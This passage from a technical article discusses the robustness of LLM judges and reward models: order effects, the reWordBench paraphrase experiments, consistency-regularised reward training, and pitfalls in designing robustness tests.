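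Brocai and Becker argue that these changes matter less than they seem to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two possible verdicts on a pair differ in log-probability by exactly the true gap in quality, so a changed verdict on two texts of nearly equal quality is weak evidence of a fault and does little harm to a ranking. Their data support this. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, while consistency on close pairs correlated at 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Gemma-3-4B changed 78% of its verdicts on the school texts and still ranked them about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which changed 22%.

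This argument applies to texts of similar quality. The Monday and Tuesday council summaries are similar only in wording, so a verdict that depends on their order is a real error.

The usual remedy has the same limitation. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the common practice of asking the judge twice, in both orders, and recording a tie if the verdict changes. This works when the two answers are equally good. For the council pair, it would remove the biased choice without selecting either answer.

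### Rewordings as a test

Reward models that score each answer alone largely avoid order effects, but they may still react to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which answer is better to the prompts and answers of an older benchmark, RewardBench. The edits included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation and wrapping the text in quotation marks. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and the best of the seven that give numerical scores lost its lead after 18 of the 28 edits.

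In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the right answer always gives its result in a box and the wrong answer always gives it under a heading, so a selector can pick the right answer by its format alone. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%.

The average loss exaggerates the problem in ordinary use because some of the edits are adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. Paraphrases are a fairer test, although a language model wrote them and may have changed some meanings. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, and paraphrasing lowered its score by 5 to 12 points, depending on the part of the benchmark.

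The researchers then trained a second model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is the human rating of answer y to prompt x, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The second term, weighted by α, penalises any difference between the two scores. On ordinary chat questions, the average loss of accuracy across all the edits fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. On mathematics and programming it fell less, from 20.7 to 15.8. The new model was less accurate than the standard one on the unedited questions in every part of the benchmark, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It was still more useful for choosing answers and for training, where another language model preferred its results to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons.

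Newer reward models have the same kind of fault. *One Bias After Another* tested five strong ones in 2026 and found that they still responded to length and to the styles of particular chatbots.

Testing only whether paraphrases score alike would be a bad test, because a model that gave every text the same score would pass. Contrast sets made only of label-changing edits can't detect a model that reacts to every edit. Tests that count ties as failures, as BUMP does, can also reward meaningless score differences. Adding a tiny random number to every score would break the ties and order about half of those pairs correctly, so ordering accuracy would rise although the model had learned nothing.

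The 2021 argument was that boundaries should be "more delicate", but a model that scores Strýcová and Hsieh 6.5 points apart already makes a very fine distinction where the difference does not matter. A fair test of the council case therefore needs a reworded summary that keeps the correct day, Tuesday, as well as the false summary that gives Monday.
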